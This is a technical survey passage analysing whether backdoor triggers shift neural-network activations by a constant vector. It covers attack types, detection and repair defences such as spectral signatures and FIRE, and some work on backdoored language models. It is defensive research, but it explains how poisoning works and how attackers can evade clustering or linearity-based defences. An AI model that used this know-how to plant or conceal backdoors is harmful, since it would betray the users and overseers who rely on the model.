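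Image models show signs of contraction. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and found that triggered images from all classes landed in a compact region near the target class. The evidence is a low-dimensional plot, so the pattern may not hold in the dimensions left out. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and found triggered samples tightly clustered and far from clean ones. It measured the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, which fell sharply as the share of poisoned data grew. Some of that fall is expected even without contraction, because each triggered sample has more triggered samples around it. Comparing the same pairs of inputs with and without the trigger avoids this problem.

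Contraction does not always erase the original classes. In models that reconstruct three-dimensional shapes, *Information Blackhole* (2026) found that shapes with the same trigger formed their own region but still grouped by class within it. The paper scores whether the distances between class centres keep their order. Neither an overall shift nor a uniform contraction changes this score, so it measures something different from the distance test.

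### Narrow cones and flat plots

Comparing the activations themselves rather than the displacements, as some researchers do, can be badly misleading. In many transformers, the activations lie in a narrow cone, so even those of unrelated inputs have a cosine near 1. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.99 for text vectors from the language model BERT and 0.9999 for the internal states of another model, Mamba-130M. We can therefore learn very little from a cosine of 0.99 between a clean prompt and its triggered version. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measures the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs at each layer as a baseline.

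Displacements are safer to compare than raw activations because the subtraction cancels any offset that all activations share, but a few very large coordinates can still dominate the cosine. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) describes such coordinates in speech models. The displacements (50, 3) and (50, −3) have a cosine of 0.99 although their second coordinates are opposite. If every added phrase moves the first coordinate by 50, the high cosine is unrelated to the backdoor. A good baseline is the displacement that a harmless phrase of the same length causes at the same position. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that some findings about narrow cones depend on fragile measures, so this baseline is probably safer than a general correction.

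Two-dimensional plots, like those of Zeng and colleagues, can make a shift look far more uniform than it is. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and researchers often plot only the first two. Suppose a trigger moves every input by 10 units along one plotted axis and also by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5, in each of 1,000 dimensions. In the plot, every point moves by about 10, give or take 0.5, so the shift looks almost constant. But the random parts have a typical length of 15.8, which is longer than the shared shift of 10, and the shared fraction is only 0.29.

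### Three ways to estimate the shift

Ahlers and colleagues estimate the trigger's shift in three ways, depending on what the defender has. If the defender has the same images with and without the trigger, averaging the differences in their activations gives the mean displacement. Subtracting cancels out each image's content, so a single pair would be enough if the shift were exactly constant.

A defender who does not know the trigger may have only a set of clean images and a set of different, triggered images. In that case, Ahlers and colleagues subtract the clean set's centroid (its average activation vector) from the triggered set's centroid. The result also reflects differences in image content unless both sets contain the same images, as they do in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

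Let μ(k) be the mean clean activation vector of class k. Let p(k) be the share of class k in the clean set and q(k) its share in the triggered set, counting images by their true class. If the trigger adds a constant v, then with enough images the difference between the centroids is

Σ q(k)(μ(k) + v) − Σ p(k) μ(k) = v + Σ (q(k) − p(k)) μ(k),

where the sums run over the classes. The last term is the bias, and collecting more images with the same mix of classes does not reduce it. Suppose two classes have clean means (0, 0) and (0, 10), and the trigger adds (4, 0). If the clean set is evenly split but 90% of the triggered images belong to the class at (0, 10), the estimate is (4, 4), which is 45 degrees off. Subtracting it moves a typical triggered image of that class from (4, 10) to (0, 6), barely on the right side of the midpoint between the classes.

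Leaving the target class out of the triggered set also causes a bias. If the clean set contains ten classes in equal numbers and the triggered set contains the nine non-target classes in equal numbers, the bias is one tenth of the vector from the target class's mean to the average of the other nine classes' means. If the trigger moves images towards the target class, the bias partly cancels the shift.

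The centroid method fails completely with only one triggered image. The estimated shift is then the vector from the clean centroid to that image's activation, so subtracting it from the activation always gives the clean centroid, and the network makes the same prediction whatever the image. In one attack that Ahlers and colleagues tested, the centroid fell in the attacker's target class, and recovered accuracy on the first image was zero.

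Ahlers and colleagues' remaining estimate needs no clean images. It subtracts the activations of a corrupted copy of a triggered image, for example a blurred one, from those of the original. This relies on blurring damaging the trigger more than the rest of the picture. Both copies show the same image, so the class mix cancels. The estimate is ρv + a, where v is the trigger's shift, ρ is the fraction of that shift that blurring removes, and a is the average change blurring causes in ordinary features. Any part of the trigger that survives shortens the estimate, and a changes its direction. They also note that a network trained on corrupted images can become insensitive to the corruption, so ρ may be close to zero for such a network.

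By default, FIRE averages the centroid and corruption estimates. Their errors have different causes, so averaging may reduce the effect of each, but there's no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

### Methods that needed only separability

Two defences from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use a network's activations to find poisoned training images. Both require much less than a constant shift to work, though people often cite them as evidence that triggers leave a consistent trace.

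For spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues collect the activations of all training images with a given label, subtract their average, and find the direction in which they vary most. They score each image by its squared component along that direction, remove the highest scorers and retrain. The method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart:

‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

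Here ε is the fraction of images that are poisoned, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. When Tran and colleagues added backdoored images of planes, labelled as birds, to the real bird images, the average activation vector, whose length was 79, moved by only about 6. But the largest singular value, which measures variation along the direction where the activations vary most, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

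The proof behind spectral signatures requires only a large enough gap between the average activations of clean and poisoned samples. It does not constrain the displacement of individual images, and the method never compares the same image with and without its trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral signatures and explains them by a consistent feature that the trigger adds to every poisoned sample, which may often be true but is not required by the proof.

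In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also sort the training data by label. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, compress them to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters. The algorithm always finds two clusters, so they need a further check for poison, such as whether one cluster is unusually small. In their tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned and legitimate samples ended up in different clusters more than 99% of the time. They suggest this is because the network gives a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, and still detects features of the stop sign. The clusters may therefore partly reflect the original class, as with the planes labelled as birds.

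Later work found that poisoned and clean images are not always separable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates them poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. Tran and colleagues had detected single-pixel triggers in the same dataset, so separability can depend on the method. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on unpoisoned models and found that activation clustering scores could not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that an attacker who expects such a defence can also train the model to remove the separation.

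*Demon in the Variant* (2019) models an activation vector as the sum of an identity vector for the input's class and a variation that has the same distribution in every class. If a trigger replaced the identity vector with the target class's and kept the variation, it would shift every stop sign by the same vector, but yield signs by a different one. Computing the shared fraction within each class as well as overall would reveal this difference, which a single average could hide.

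### Adding, subtracting and projecting out

All these measures treat every direction in activation space alike, but the later layers respond more to some directions than to others. A large remainder that has no effect on those layers lowers the shared fraction without harming a repair, while a small one can push an input into the wrong class. To test whether the shift affects the network's output, researchers have to change the activations or weights and measure the result. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) add the mean displacement to clean images and measure the attack success rate, then subtract it from triggered images and measure recovered accuracy. They also remove its direction from the network's weights.

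Adding the vector and checking for the target label is the easiest test to pass, because many vectors can produce that label. A large mean displacement doesn't indicate that the vector controls the output either. Across 50 behaviours in language models, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how well steering worked. A random vector of the same length is a useful baseline.

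Subtraction is a more demanding test because the correct answer differs from image to image, but it can succeed for the wrong reason. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that subtracting the vector in late layers may simply stop the network from ever predicting the target class. One could check this by skipping the subtraction and taking the network's highest-scoring class other than the target. If that recovers the true label just as often, we learn little from the subtraction about how the trigger works.

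Projection removes the component along the trigger direction instead of a fixed amount. Let c be an input's clean activations, b its displacement and x = c + b its triggered activations. Let u be the mean displacement m scaled to length one, and μ the clean centroid. Subtraction gives

x − m = c + (b − m),

which is exactly c if the shift is constant. The projection that Ahlers and colleagues use gives

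x − (u·(x − μ)) u = c + [b − (u·b) u] − (u·(c − μ)) u.

The term in square brackets is the part of b perpendicular to the mean displacement. Subtraction also leaves that part in place, so neither method can fully undo the displacements (4, 4) and (4, −4).

Along u, subtraction is off by u·b − ‖m‖, the difference between this input's displacement and the average. Projection avoids this error but erases the input's own clean deviation from the centroid, u·(c − μ). On average, projection comes closer to the clean activations when displacements vary more along u than clean activations do. It repairs the displacements (1, 0) and (7, 0) exactly if all clean inputs have the same first coordinate. If clean inputs lie at −5 and 5 on that axis, projection leaves errors of 5, while subtraction leaves errors of 3. Ahlers and colleagues found that projection helped against some attacks and made repair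 worse against others.

Directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues used on refusal, projects towards zero instead of the clean centroid. It therefore also removes the part of the clean average that lies along u, which can be large when activations crowd into a narrow cone. Like Arditi and colleagues, Karayalçin and colleagues also build this operation into the weights, replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

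W − u uᵀ W.

Because the edit changes how the network processes clean images too, the test counts as a repair only if clean accuracy survives.

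## When theory predicts a constant shift: trigger type, depth and architecture

At the first layer of an image classifier, the trigger displacement depends only on the layer's weights and how the trigger changes the pixels, so simple algebra can show whether it is constant. In deeper layers, it also depends on what the network learned in training, and theory can only give conditions under which the displacement should be constant.

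### The first layer

The weighted sums in the first layer are linear in the pixels of the image x. This includes convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. If the layer has the weight matrix W and the trigger changes the pixels by δ(x), the displacement before the first non-linear function is therefore

Wδ(x).

The table applies this to the attacks described earlier. Its entries are derived from the attacks' definitions and are not published findings. Here x̄ is the average image, m is the mask that marks the patch's location, p is the patch's content, k is a picture blended in at strength α, A is the warp matrix, and I is the identity matrix.

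| Trigger | Displacement | Mean displacement | Image that remains after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed added pattern (FTrojan) | Wδ | Wδ | The original |
| Patch (BadNets) | W(m·(p − x)) | W(m·(p − x̄)) | The original, with average content where the patch was |
| Blended picture | αW(k − x) | αW(k − x̄) | The original, slightly faded: (1 − α)x + αx̄ |
| Warp (WaNet) | W(A − I)x | W(A − I)x̄, usually small | Still warped |
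| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | W times the rounding error | Close to zero | Still short of colours |
| A pattern for each image (InputAware) | Wδ(x) | W times the average change | The original plus whatever sets its pattern apart from the average |

With a patch, the variation depends on the patch's colour as well as on what it covers. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the covered pixels average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a white patch raises each of them by 0.5 on average. The shared fraction of the pixel change is then 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.8. A mid-grey patch causes a mean change of zero, so its shared fraction is also zero, although a network could still learn to recognise it.

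A low shared fraction need not make repair difficult, as with blended triggers. If the pixel statistics are the same and the blended picture is random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shared fraction is only about 0.57 at any strength α. Yet at α = 0.2, subtracting the mean shift leaves an image with 80% of its original deviation from the average image, which a classifier should usually still recognise. The part of the shift that remains does little harm because it is a faint negative of the image.

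A fixed warp moves pixels and interpolates between them, which is a linear operation with no constant term. The average change it makes to images therefore equals the change it makes to the average image. That image is usually a smooth blur that warping hardly alters, so subtracting the average change would undo almost none of the warp. BppAttack's rounding changes a pixel value by at most about ±4 on a 0–255 scale, and these errors nearly cancel over many images. For these two attacks, and for InputAware, any large constant shift has to arise later in the network.

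### Consistency in a network without a backdoor

A constant shift at the first layer is no evidence that the network has learned anything about the trigger, because the untrained network in the earlier example has one too.

Ahlers and colleagues tried to repair networks by subtracting the mean displacement at five places, the first directly after the first convolution. Subtracting it there has exactly the same effect as subtracting the average pixel change from the input image. The repair worked there for fixed patterns such as FTrojan, which is useful to a defender, but it could have worked just as well if later layers represented the trigger in a complicated way.

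Ahlers and colleagues tested only backdoored networks. To find what training added to the displacements, researchers would also have to measure them in an unpoisoned network with the same architecture, images and trigger, and compare the two networks layer by layer.

*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this control. It compared a clean image classifier with classifiers backdoored by 11 attacks, using the 1% of neurons in the 12th layer that contributed most on triggered images. In the clean classifier, a BadNets patch left the distribution of these neurons' activations indistinguishable from normal. In the backdoored classifiers, the distribution shifted a lot. So the deep shift seems to come from training, at least for a small patch. However, two distributions can match even when the activations for individual images change, and the clean classifier was tested with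 only one kind of trigger. A pattern that covers the whole image might still have a consistent effect at that depth in a clean classifier.

If an attacker planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a language model, the original model can serve as the control. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and averages the difference in each sparse-autoencoder feature. This cancels the effect that the extra words have on any model, but not the changes that fine-tuning made on all prompts. Subtracting the same difference measured on clean prompts would remove those too, leaving the backdoored model's displacement minus the clean model's. If the two networks were trained separately, their coordinates do not correspond, so only summary measures such as the shared fraction can be compared.

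A clean model used as a control can still respond to the trigger. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) trained a face classifier without any trigger images. For one pair of people, sunglasses still made it mistake the first person for the second 26% of the time. They suspect that the second person's ordinary glasses looked similar to the sunglasses. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) prove for a simple model that a clean classifier responds to any trigger that overlaps with the features that distinguish the classes.

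### Deeper layers and the Jacobian

For a small pixel change δ, the displacement at any later layer is approximately

b(x) ≈ J(x)δ,

where the Jacobian J(x) is a matrix of the rates at which each activation changes with each pixel, starting from image x. If J(x)δ is the same for all images, a fixed added pattern causes a constant shift. The Jacobians do not have to agree in every respect, only in what they do to this one pattern.

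In a simple ReLU network, the Jacobian is a product

J(x) = D(ℓ) W(ℓ) ⋯ D(1) W(1),

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active on x and a 0 for every neuron that is not. The weights are the same for all images, so any disagreement comes from the D matrices, which act as gates that let a small shift through or block it.

A single ReLU layer can make a constant shift vary considerably between images. Suppose a small, perfectly constant shift reaches a layer in which each neuron is active on a share q of the images. Each neuron's mean shift is then q times the incoming shift, and its mean squared shift is q times the square of the incoming shift, so the shared fraction falls from 1 to q² / q = q. If every neuron is active on half the images, the shared fraction drops to 0.5. With independent ReLU gates and random weights, a second such layer would bring it to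 about 0.25. Real gates are not independent, and this calculation is an illustration rather than a published result, but it shows why we should not expect a constant pixel change to stay constant.

The architecture affects how quickly the shift stops being constant across inputs as it passes through the layers. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input. Where the input passes through unchanged, so does its shift, and only the shift in the block's output can vary. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, scales and offsets each channel by stored amounts when the network is in use, so a constant shift stays constant. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, divides by the standard deviation of the current input's activations, so the same shift comes out half as large for an input whose activations vary twice as widely.

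Research on attacks against ordinary networks suggests that their Jacobians are somewhat similar across inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found single, barely visible patterns that make an unpoisoned classifier mislabel most images. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) constructed such patterns from the Jacobians of hidden layers. Patterns built using only 64 images fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

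The method in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) looks for a pattern ε that makes J(x)ε large on average over a batch. It scores a pattern by the length of the shift, not its direction, so a pattern could push the activations of two images equally far in opposite directions and still score well. These results show that networks amplify the same input patterns across images, but not that the patterns shift every image's activations by the same vector.

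The approximation b(x) ≈ J(x)δ is also least reliable for backdoors, because a working trigger usually switches on neurons that are inactive on clean images. For example, a detector neuron might compute ReLU(z − 5), where z is near 0 on clean images and the trigger raises it by 10. The neuron is inactive on a clean image, so the Jacobian predicts no change, but the trigger raises the activation from 0 to about 5. If z varies between −1 and 1 on clean images, the rise varies between 4 and 6, so the detector's contribution to the shift has a constant direction but a varying length.

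### How training can produce a shared shift

Training gives the network a reason to treat different trigger patterns alike, since all triggered training images carry the attacker's label in the usual attack. A detector can respond to whatever they have in common, such as the distortions left by one particular warp. Even if the strength of its response z varies, two ReLU neurons are enough to even it out:

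ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

is 0 whenever z is below 0, and exactly 1 whenever z is above 1. If clean images always give a negative z and triggered images give anything from 2 to 10, the next layer can add precisely the same vector for every triggered image.

Training can turn a varied input pattern into a constant shift, but lowering the loss does not by itself require one. The network outputs the attacker's label whenever the target class has the highest score, and the margin can differ from image to image. The shifts can also differ in any direction that does not affect the final layer's output.

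Seddik and Seddik analyse the simplest network in which a trigger detector can form. Their data consist of two classes scattered around opposite means. The attacker adds a vector αv to a small fraction π of one class and relabels those points as the other class. The network combines a linear term with the square of one learned feature, t = u·x.

Without feature learning, the classifier responds only to the shift in the mean of the poisoned points. Its tilt against the trigger is proportional to πα, and the trigger moves a test point by α, so the effect grows with πα². To get the same effect with a hundredth of the poisoned data, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong. With feature learning, the direction u that overlaps most with the trigger is v, adjusted for the noise in the data, and the squared term turns u into a trigger detector. The effect then grows with πα⁴, so the same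 reduction in poisoned data requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the weights by gradient descent, the learned direction reached 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap.

These published results concern how strong a trigger must be, but the model also allows a direct check of the constant-shift assumption. The trigger raises the feature t by the same amount, s = α(u·v), for every input. After squaring, the increase is

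(t + s)² − t² = s² + 2st,

which varies with the input's own value of t. In the model's units, t has a standard deviation of 1, and for a trigger unrelated to the classes its clean average is 0. The increase therefore varies by 2/s of its mean, or 20% for s = 10. A stronger trigger produces a more nearly constant shift, even though the detector is non-linear. Because the trigger is a fixed vector from the start, the model cannot show whether networks also unify triggers that vary from image to image.

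Much of the evidence for shared trigger neurons also comes from that easier case. Iwahana and colleagues justify averaging activation changes over images on the grounds that the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons in different images. They cite Zheng and colleagues for this claim, whose measure was introduced with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10.

A trigger's effect on the predicted label often appears late in the network. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, tracked triggered images and genuine images of the target class through two kinds of network. In the second half of the layers, the genuine images began to approach the centre of the target class first. The triggered images stayed farther away until a particular layer, where the trigger took effect and they moved closer.

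Together with the Jacobian argument, this suggests that the shift changes with depth differently for each kind of trigger. For a fixed pattern, the early shift comes from the pixels and gradually becomes less consistent as it passes through the gates, though a learned shift may dominate later. For a warp or a pattern made for each image, only the learned shift can be large and consistent, so consistency should begin low and rise. This prediction is derived from theory, but it fits Ahlers and colleagues' finding that fixed patterns are easiest to repair early and InputAware only near the end.

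### When all triggered inputs end up at one point

A network can also make the activations of triggered inputs too similar. If every triggered input produces the same activations c at some layer, the mean displacement is c − μ, where μ is the clean centroid. Subtracting it moves every triggered input to μ, as in the earlier example with two inputs, and the true label is lost. With nine equally common non-target classes, recovered accuracy could be at most one in nine.

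Theory gives a reason to expect something like a constant shift near the output. When training continues after a classifier fits all its training data, the last hidden activations of each class often concentrate around the class mean, and the class means spread out symmetrically. Researchers call this neural collapse. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* argues that because poisoned images carry the target label, neural collapse should draw their activations to the target class's mean as well.

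In ideal neural collapse, all class means are equally far apart, so any two of them form an equilateral triangle with the target class's mean. The displacements of triggered images from two different classes follow two sides of that triangle, so they are 60 degrees apart, however many classes there are. With ten classes, the shared fraction over the nine non-target classes is 5/9, or about 0.56. A value near 0.56 at the last hidden layer would therefore be a warning that the original class has disappeared. These figures come from the published geometry of neural collapse, not from published measurements of displacements.

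*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* found a strong but incomplete collapse. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the clean means of the nine non-target classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's clean mean. Their triggered means lay only 1.1 to 1.8 units from it, so no two of them can have been more than 3.4 units apart. The spread within each class fell to 40–90% of its clean value. The target class's own mean also moved 1.9 units when its images carried the trigger. The trigger therefore seems to move images towards a separate region near the target class rather than onto its clean mean.

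Other work also finds that networks represent triggered images differently from ordinary members of the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) compares activations by cosine similarity and finds that triggered images are less similar to target-class images than target-class images are to each other. This similarity to the target class was weaker in deep layers than in early ones for most attacks, but not for InputAware or BppAttack.

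Poisoning can also disturb neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. This measure is zero in complete collapse. On GTSRB it rose from 0.16 in a clean network to 1.35 with 5% poisoned data and 5.06 with 20%. On CIFAR-10 there was no clear difference.

Part of the rise on GTSRB could come from counting triggered images as members of the target class, which would then contain two clusters. But at 20% poisoning, the class with the nearest mean differed from the class the network predicted for 17% of training images, averaged equally over the 43 classes. As one of 43 classes, the target class could account for only about two percentage points of that, so the disturbance reached other classes too. The results from Gu, Javidi and colleagues are therefore a good reason not to assume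 the ideal geometry in a heavily poisoned network.

Whether an incomplete collapse destroys the label depends on the centroid. For the contraction described earlier, in which the trigger shrinks all distances to a fraction κ, subtracting the mean displacement leaves

μ + κ(h(x) − μ).

In the last hidden layer, class scores are a linear function of the activations. If all classes score equally at μ, the true class still scores highest for any κ above zero. If the target class outscores the true class by 1 at μ, but the true class outscores the target by 10 at the clean activations, repair works only for κ above 1/11. So a modest amount of surviving information may be enough, provided the centroid μ does not favour the wrong class.

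A backdoored network may well default to the target class when a repair erases what was particular to the image. *APEX* (2026) added so much random noise to networks' activations that little information about the input remained, and the backdoored networks then predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs. This is indirect evidence, because noisy activations are not the same as the centroid.

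Language models may behave similarly at their final layer. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), triggered prompts formed clusters there that were clearly separate from normal prompts, while the pattern at layer 17 was less regular. Prompts that triggered a newly planted backdoor clustered near those for an existing one, even though the two backdoors had different triggers and outputs. This evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which preserve neighbourhoods but distort distances, so they cannot show whether the prompts only shifted in the same way or also lost the differences between them.

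### What an attention head writes

Transformers can also produce a nearly constant shift through attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token. It then weights each token by the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so the weights sum to one. The head writes the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors to the residual stream.

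Let o be what the head writes on a clean prompt, and add one trigger token with value vector u. If the trigger receives weight a, the other tokens share the remaining 1 − a in the same proportions as before. The head now writes au + (1 − a)o, so its output changes by

au − ao.

This result, derived from the definition of attention, has the same form as blending a picture into an image, with the attention weight a as the blending strength. If the head outputs almost nothing on clean prompts, o is close to zero and the shift is approximately a times the fixed vector u, so it is constant as long as a is. If a is close to 1, the head's output is close to u on every prompt, but the rest of the residual stream still carries information about the prompt.

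The attention weight on the trigger depends on how many other tokens the head can attend to. If the trigger scores 8 and all other tokens score 0, it receives a weight of 0.97 among 100 other tokens, 0.75 among 1,000 and 0.23 among 10,000. Raising its score to 12 keeps the weight at 0.94 even among 10,000. A head that scores the trigger far above other tokens therefore produces a more uniform shift than one that scores it only slightly above them. The score also depends on the token at which the head computes its output, so the shift can differ between positions in the same prompt.

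The trigger's value vector can also vary between prompts. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on itself and the tokens before it. If the trigger always comes first, or always follows the same system prompt, its value vector is identical in every prompt. If it comes after the user's question, earlier layers have mixed information from the question into its activations. Inserting a trigger can also move the other tokens to new positions and change their attention scores.

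In a vision transformer, a patch trigger changes existing tokens because the number of image tokens is fixed. If the changed token had little attention weight before the change, the formula is nearly the same. A warp alters tokens across the whole image, so no single value vector represents the trigger at the first layer.

Once an attention head has written a constant vector to the residual stream, the stream carries it forward, although later blocks may partly cancel it or add contributions that vary with the prompt. A constant shift can therefore persist through a transformer, but it may not account for most of the displacement.

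### Orthogonality and linearity

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known theoretical account of backdoors in these terms. Its two central properties, orthogonality and linearity, are different from the constant-shift assumption, though they sound close to it.

Orthogonality concerns the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues treat training as two stages, in which the network first learns the backdoor and then the normal task. Let θ(b) be the weights after the first stage and θ(c) the weights after the second. For small changes in the weights, the output on a triggered input x changes by approximately

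∇f(x, θ(b)) · (θ(c) − θ(b)),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the product is zero and the second stage leaves the backdoor intact. The proof assumes both that the vectors are perpendicular and that the network is wide enough for this linear approximation to hold.

Their experiments support the two stages. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the BadNets attack already succeeded every time after 10 rounds of training, when clean accuracy was only 71%. In another run, they trained for 10 rounds on poisoned data and then 100 rounds on clean data alone, and the attack still worked every time.

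The evidence for perpendicularity is weaker. They found that the angle between the average gradients for clean and triggered images was 79 degrees for BadNets, 65 for WaNet and 43 for an attack triggered by a combination of ordinary objects. They count about 70 degrees as orthogonal, although its cosine is 0.34 rather than 0. In any case, two gradients in weight space can be perpendicular whatever the trigger does to the hidden activations.

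Linearity concerns how outputs depend on inputs when the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues propose that if an attack succeeds nearly every time, a hyperplane (a flat boundary) can capture the backdoor behaviour. They argue that triggers drive certain neurons to such high values that their ReLU gates stay open, and a ReLU network with open gates is linear. This argument rests on an observation about trained networks, not on a proof that every successful backdoor works that way.

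To measure linearity, they selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on triggered images, added random noise to the inputs of this sub-network, and fitted a linear regression to predict the changes in each layer's output from the changes in its input. The score is R², the share of the output variation that the regression explains. A clean network scored 0.47. Seven of 13 attacks scored at least 0.99, including BadNets, blending and InputAware, while WaNet scored 0.82.

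Displacements can vary widely even when the score is perfect. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2z), and let a trigger raise z from −5 to 4 in one input and from −1 to 8 in another. The neuron is exactly linear around both triggered inputs, and the trigger raises z by 9 each time. But the activation rises by 8 in the first case and by 16 in the second, because the neuron outputs 0 whenever z is negative. Conversely, the two-neuron detector described above gives every triggered input the same shift because it is insensitive to small changes, so a regression on added noise would have no variation to explain.

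High linearity supports one step of the Jacobian argument. It suggests that the most important gates are open for nearly all triggered inputs, so a further small change affects them all in much the same way. But an attacker can avoid high linearity. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a blended trigger while keeping its weights close to those of a clean network, linearity fell to 0.66 and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time.

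## Tests in convolutional image classifiers

In their FIRE study, Ahlers and colleagues ran the most direct test of the constant-shift assumption in image classifiers. They ran 100 images through each backdoored network, with and without its known trigger, and computed the mean displacement in activations at several depths. They then subtracted this mean from the activations of triggered images and counted how often the network gave the true label.

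### Subtracting the mean displacement at five depths

The experiment covers seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and data, for a total of 21 configurations. The combinations are PreActResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 trained on GTSRB, and PreActResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10. Both are residual convolutional networks, with 18 and 34 layers. Six of the attacks are BadNets, blended pictures, BppAttack, FTrojan, InputAware and WaNet. In the seventh, called Blind, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss. The poisoning rate is 10%.

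Ahlers and colleagues repaired each network at one depth at a time. Depth 1 directly follows the first convolution, and depths 2 to 5 each follow one of the four main groups of layers. The table gives the recovered accuracy for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in percent, rounded to one decimal place.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | No repair | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
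| BadNets | 91.8 | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended | 93.6 | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| Blind | 80.2 | 0.4 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| BppAttack | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| InputAware | 91.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |

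Every attack in the table has a depth at which subtraction restores most of the true labels, but that depth varies by attack. For FTrojan, recovered accuracy is 93.52% at depth 1, almost equal to clean accuracy, and falls to 38.91% at depth 5. For WaNet, subtraction does little at the first two depths, but recovered accuracy reaches 89.69% at depth 3. For InputAware, subtraction works only at depth 5, where recovered accuracy is 88.13%.

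In 10 of the 21 configurations, recovered accuracy at the best depth comes within one percentage point of clean accuracy. Ahlers and colleagues write that this happens in over half, but their table shows only ten. One of the ten is Blind on GTSRB, where training failed. That network classified only 57.28% of clean images correctly, and it gave 41.23% of triggered images their true label without repair. Excluding it makes the count 9 of 20.

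The largest gaps are also on GTSRB, with 11.84 points for BppAttack and 13.41 for InputAware. Elsewhere the gap is at most 5.29 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ahlers and colleagues chose the depth that gave the best results. A defender could do that only with labelled triggered images.

For five of the attacks, the best depth was the same in all three networks: depth 1 for blended pictures and FTrojan, depth 3 for BppAttack and WaNet, and depth 5 for InputAware. Ahlers and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends mainly on the attack. However, the three networks belong to one family, and both datasets consist of small images.

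### How well the results fit the theory

The algebra of the first layer predicts the results at depth 1 well. Subtraction there should work for FTrojan, blended pictures and BadNets, and all three have recovered accuracies above 91%. It should do little against BppAttack, WaNet and InputAware, and it does fail for them.

WaNet does slightly better at depth 1 than this would suggest, especially on GTSRB, where recovered accuracy rises from 7.06% to 26.75%. One possible reason is that the traffic signs are roughly centred, so the average image has edges for the warp to move and the mean displacement is not negligible. Another is that Nguyen and Tran trained the network to ignore all warps but one, so even a small disturbance might make the warp unrecognisable.

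As theory also predicted, a learned shift appears in later layers for these three attacks. On CIFAR-10 it appears earliest for BppAttack, perhaps because dithering leaves a fine texture that small filters can detect. It appears latest for InputAware, whose classifier Nguyen and Tran trained to ignore patterns made for other images. The network therefore has to detect whether the pattern matches the image, and the result may become a shared shift only in the last group of layers.

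The number of ReLU gates can't be the main reason for the decline. Gates can make a constant shift vary between images, so under that explanation repair should work less well after more layers. But at depth 4, repair recovers 85.22% of labels for FTrojan in PreActResNet34 and only 55.13% in PreActResNet18, although PreActResNet34 has more layers before that point.

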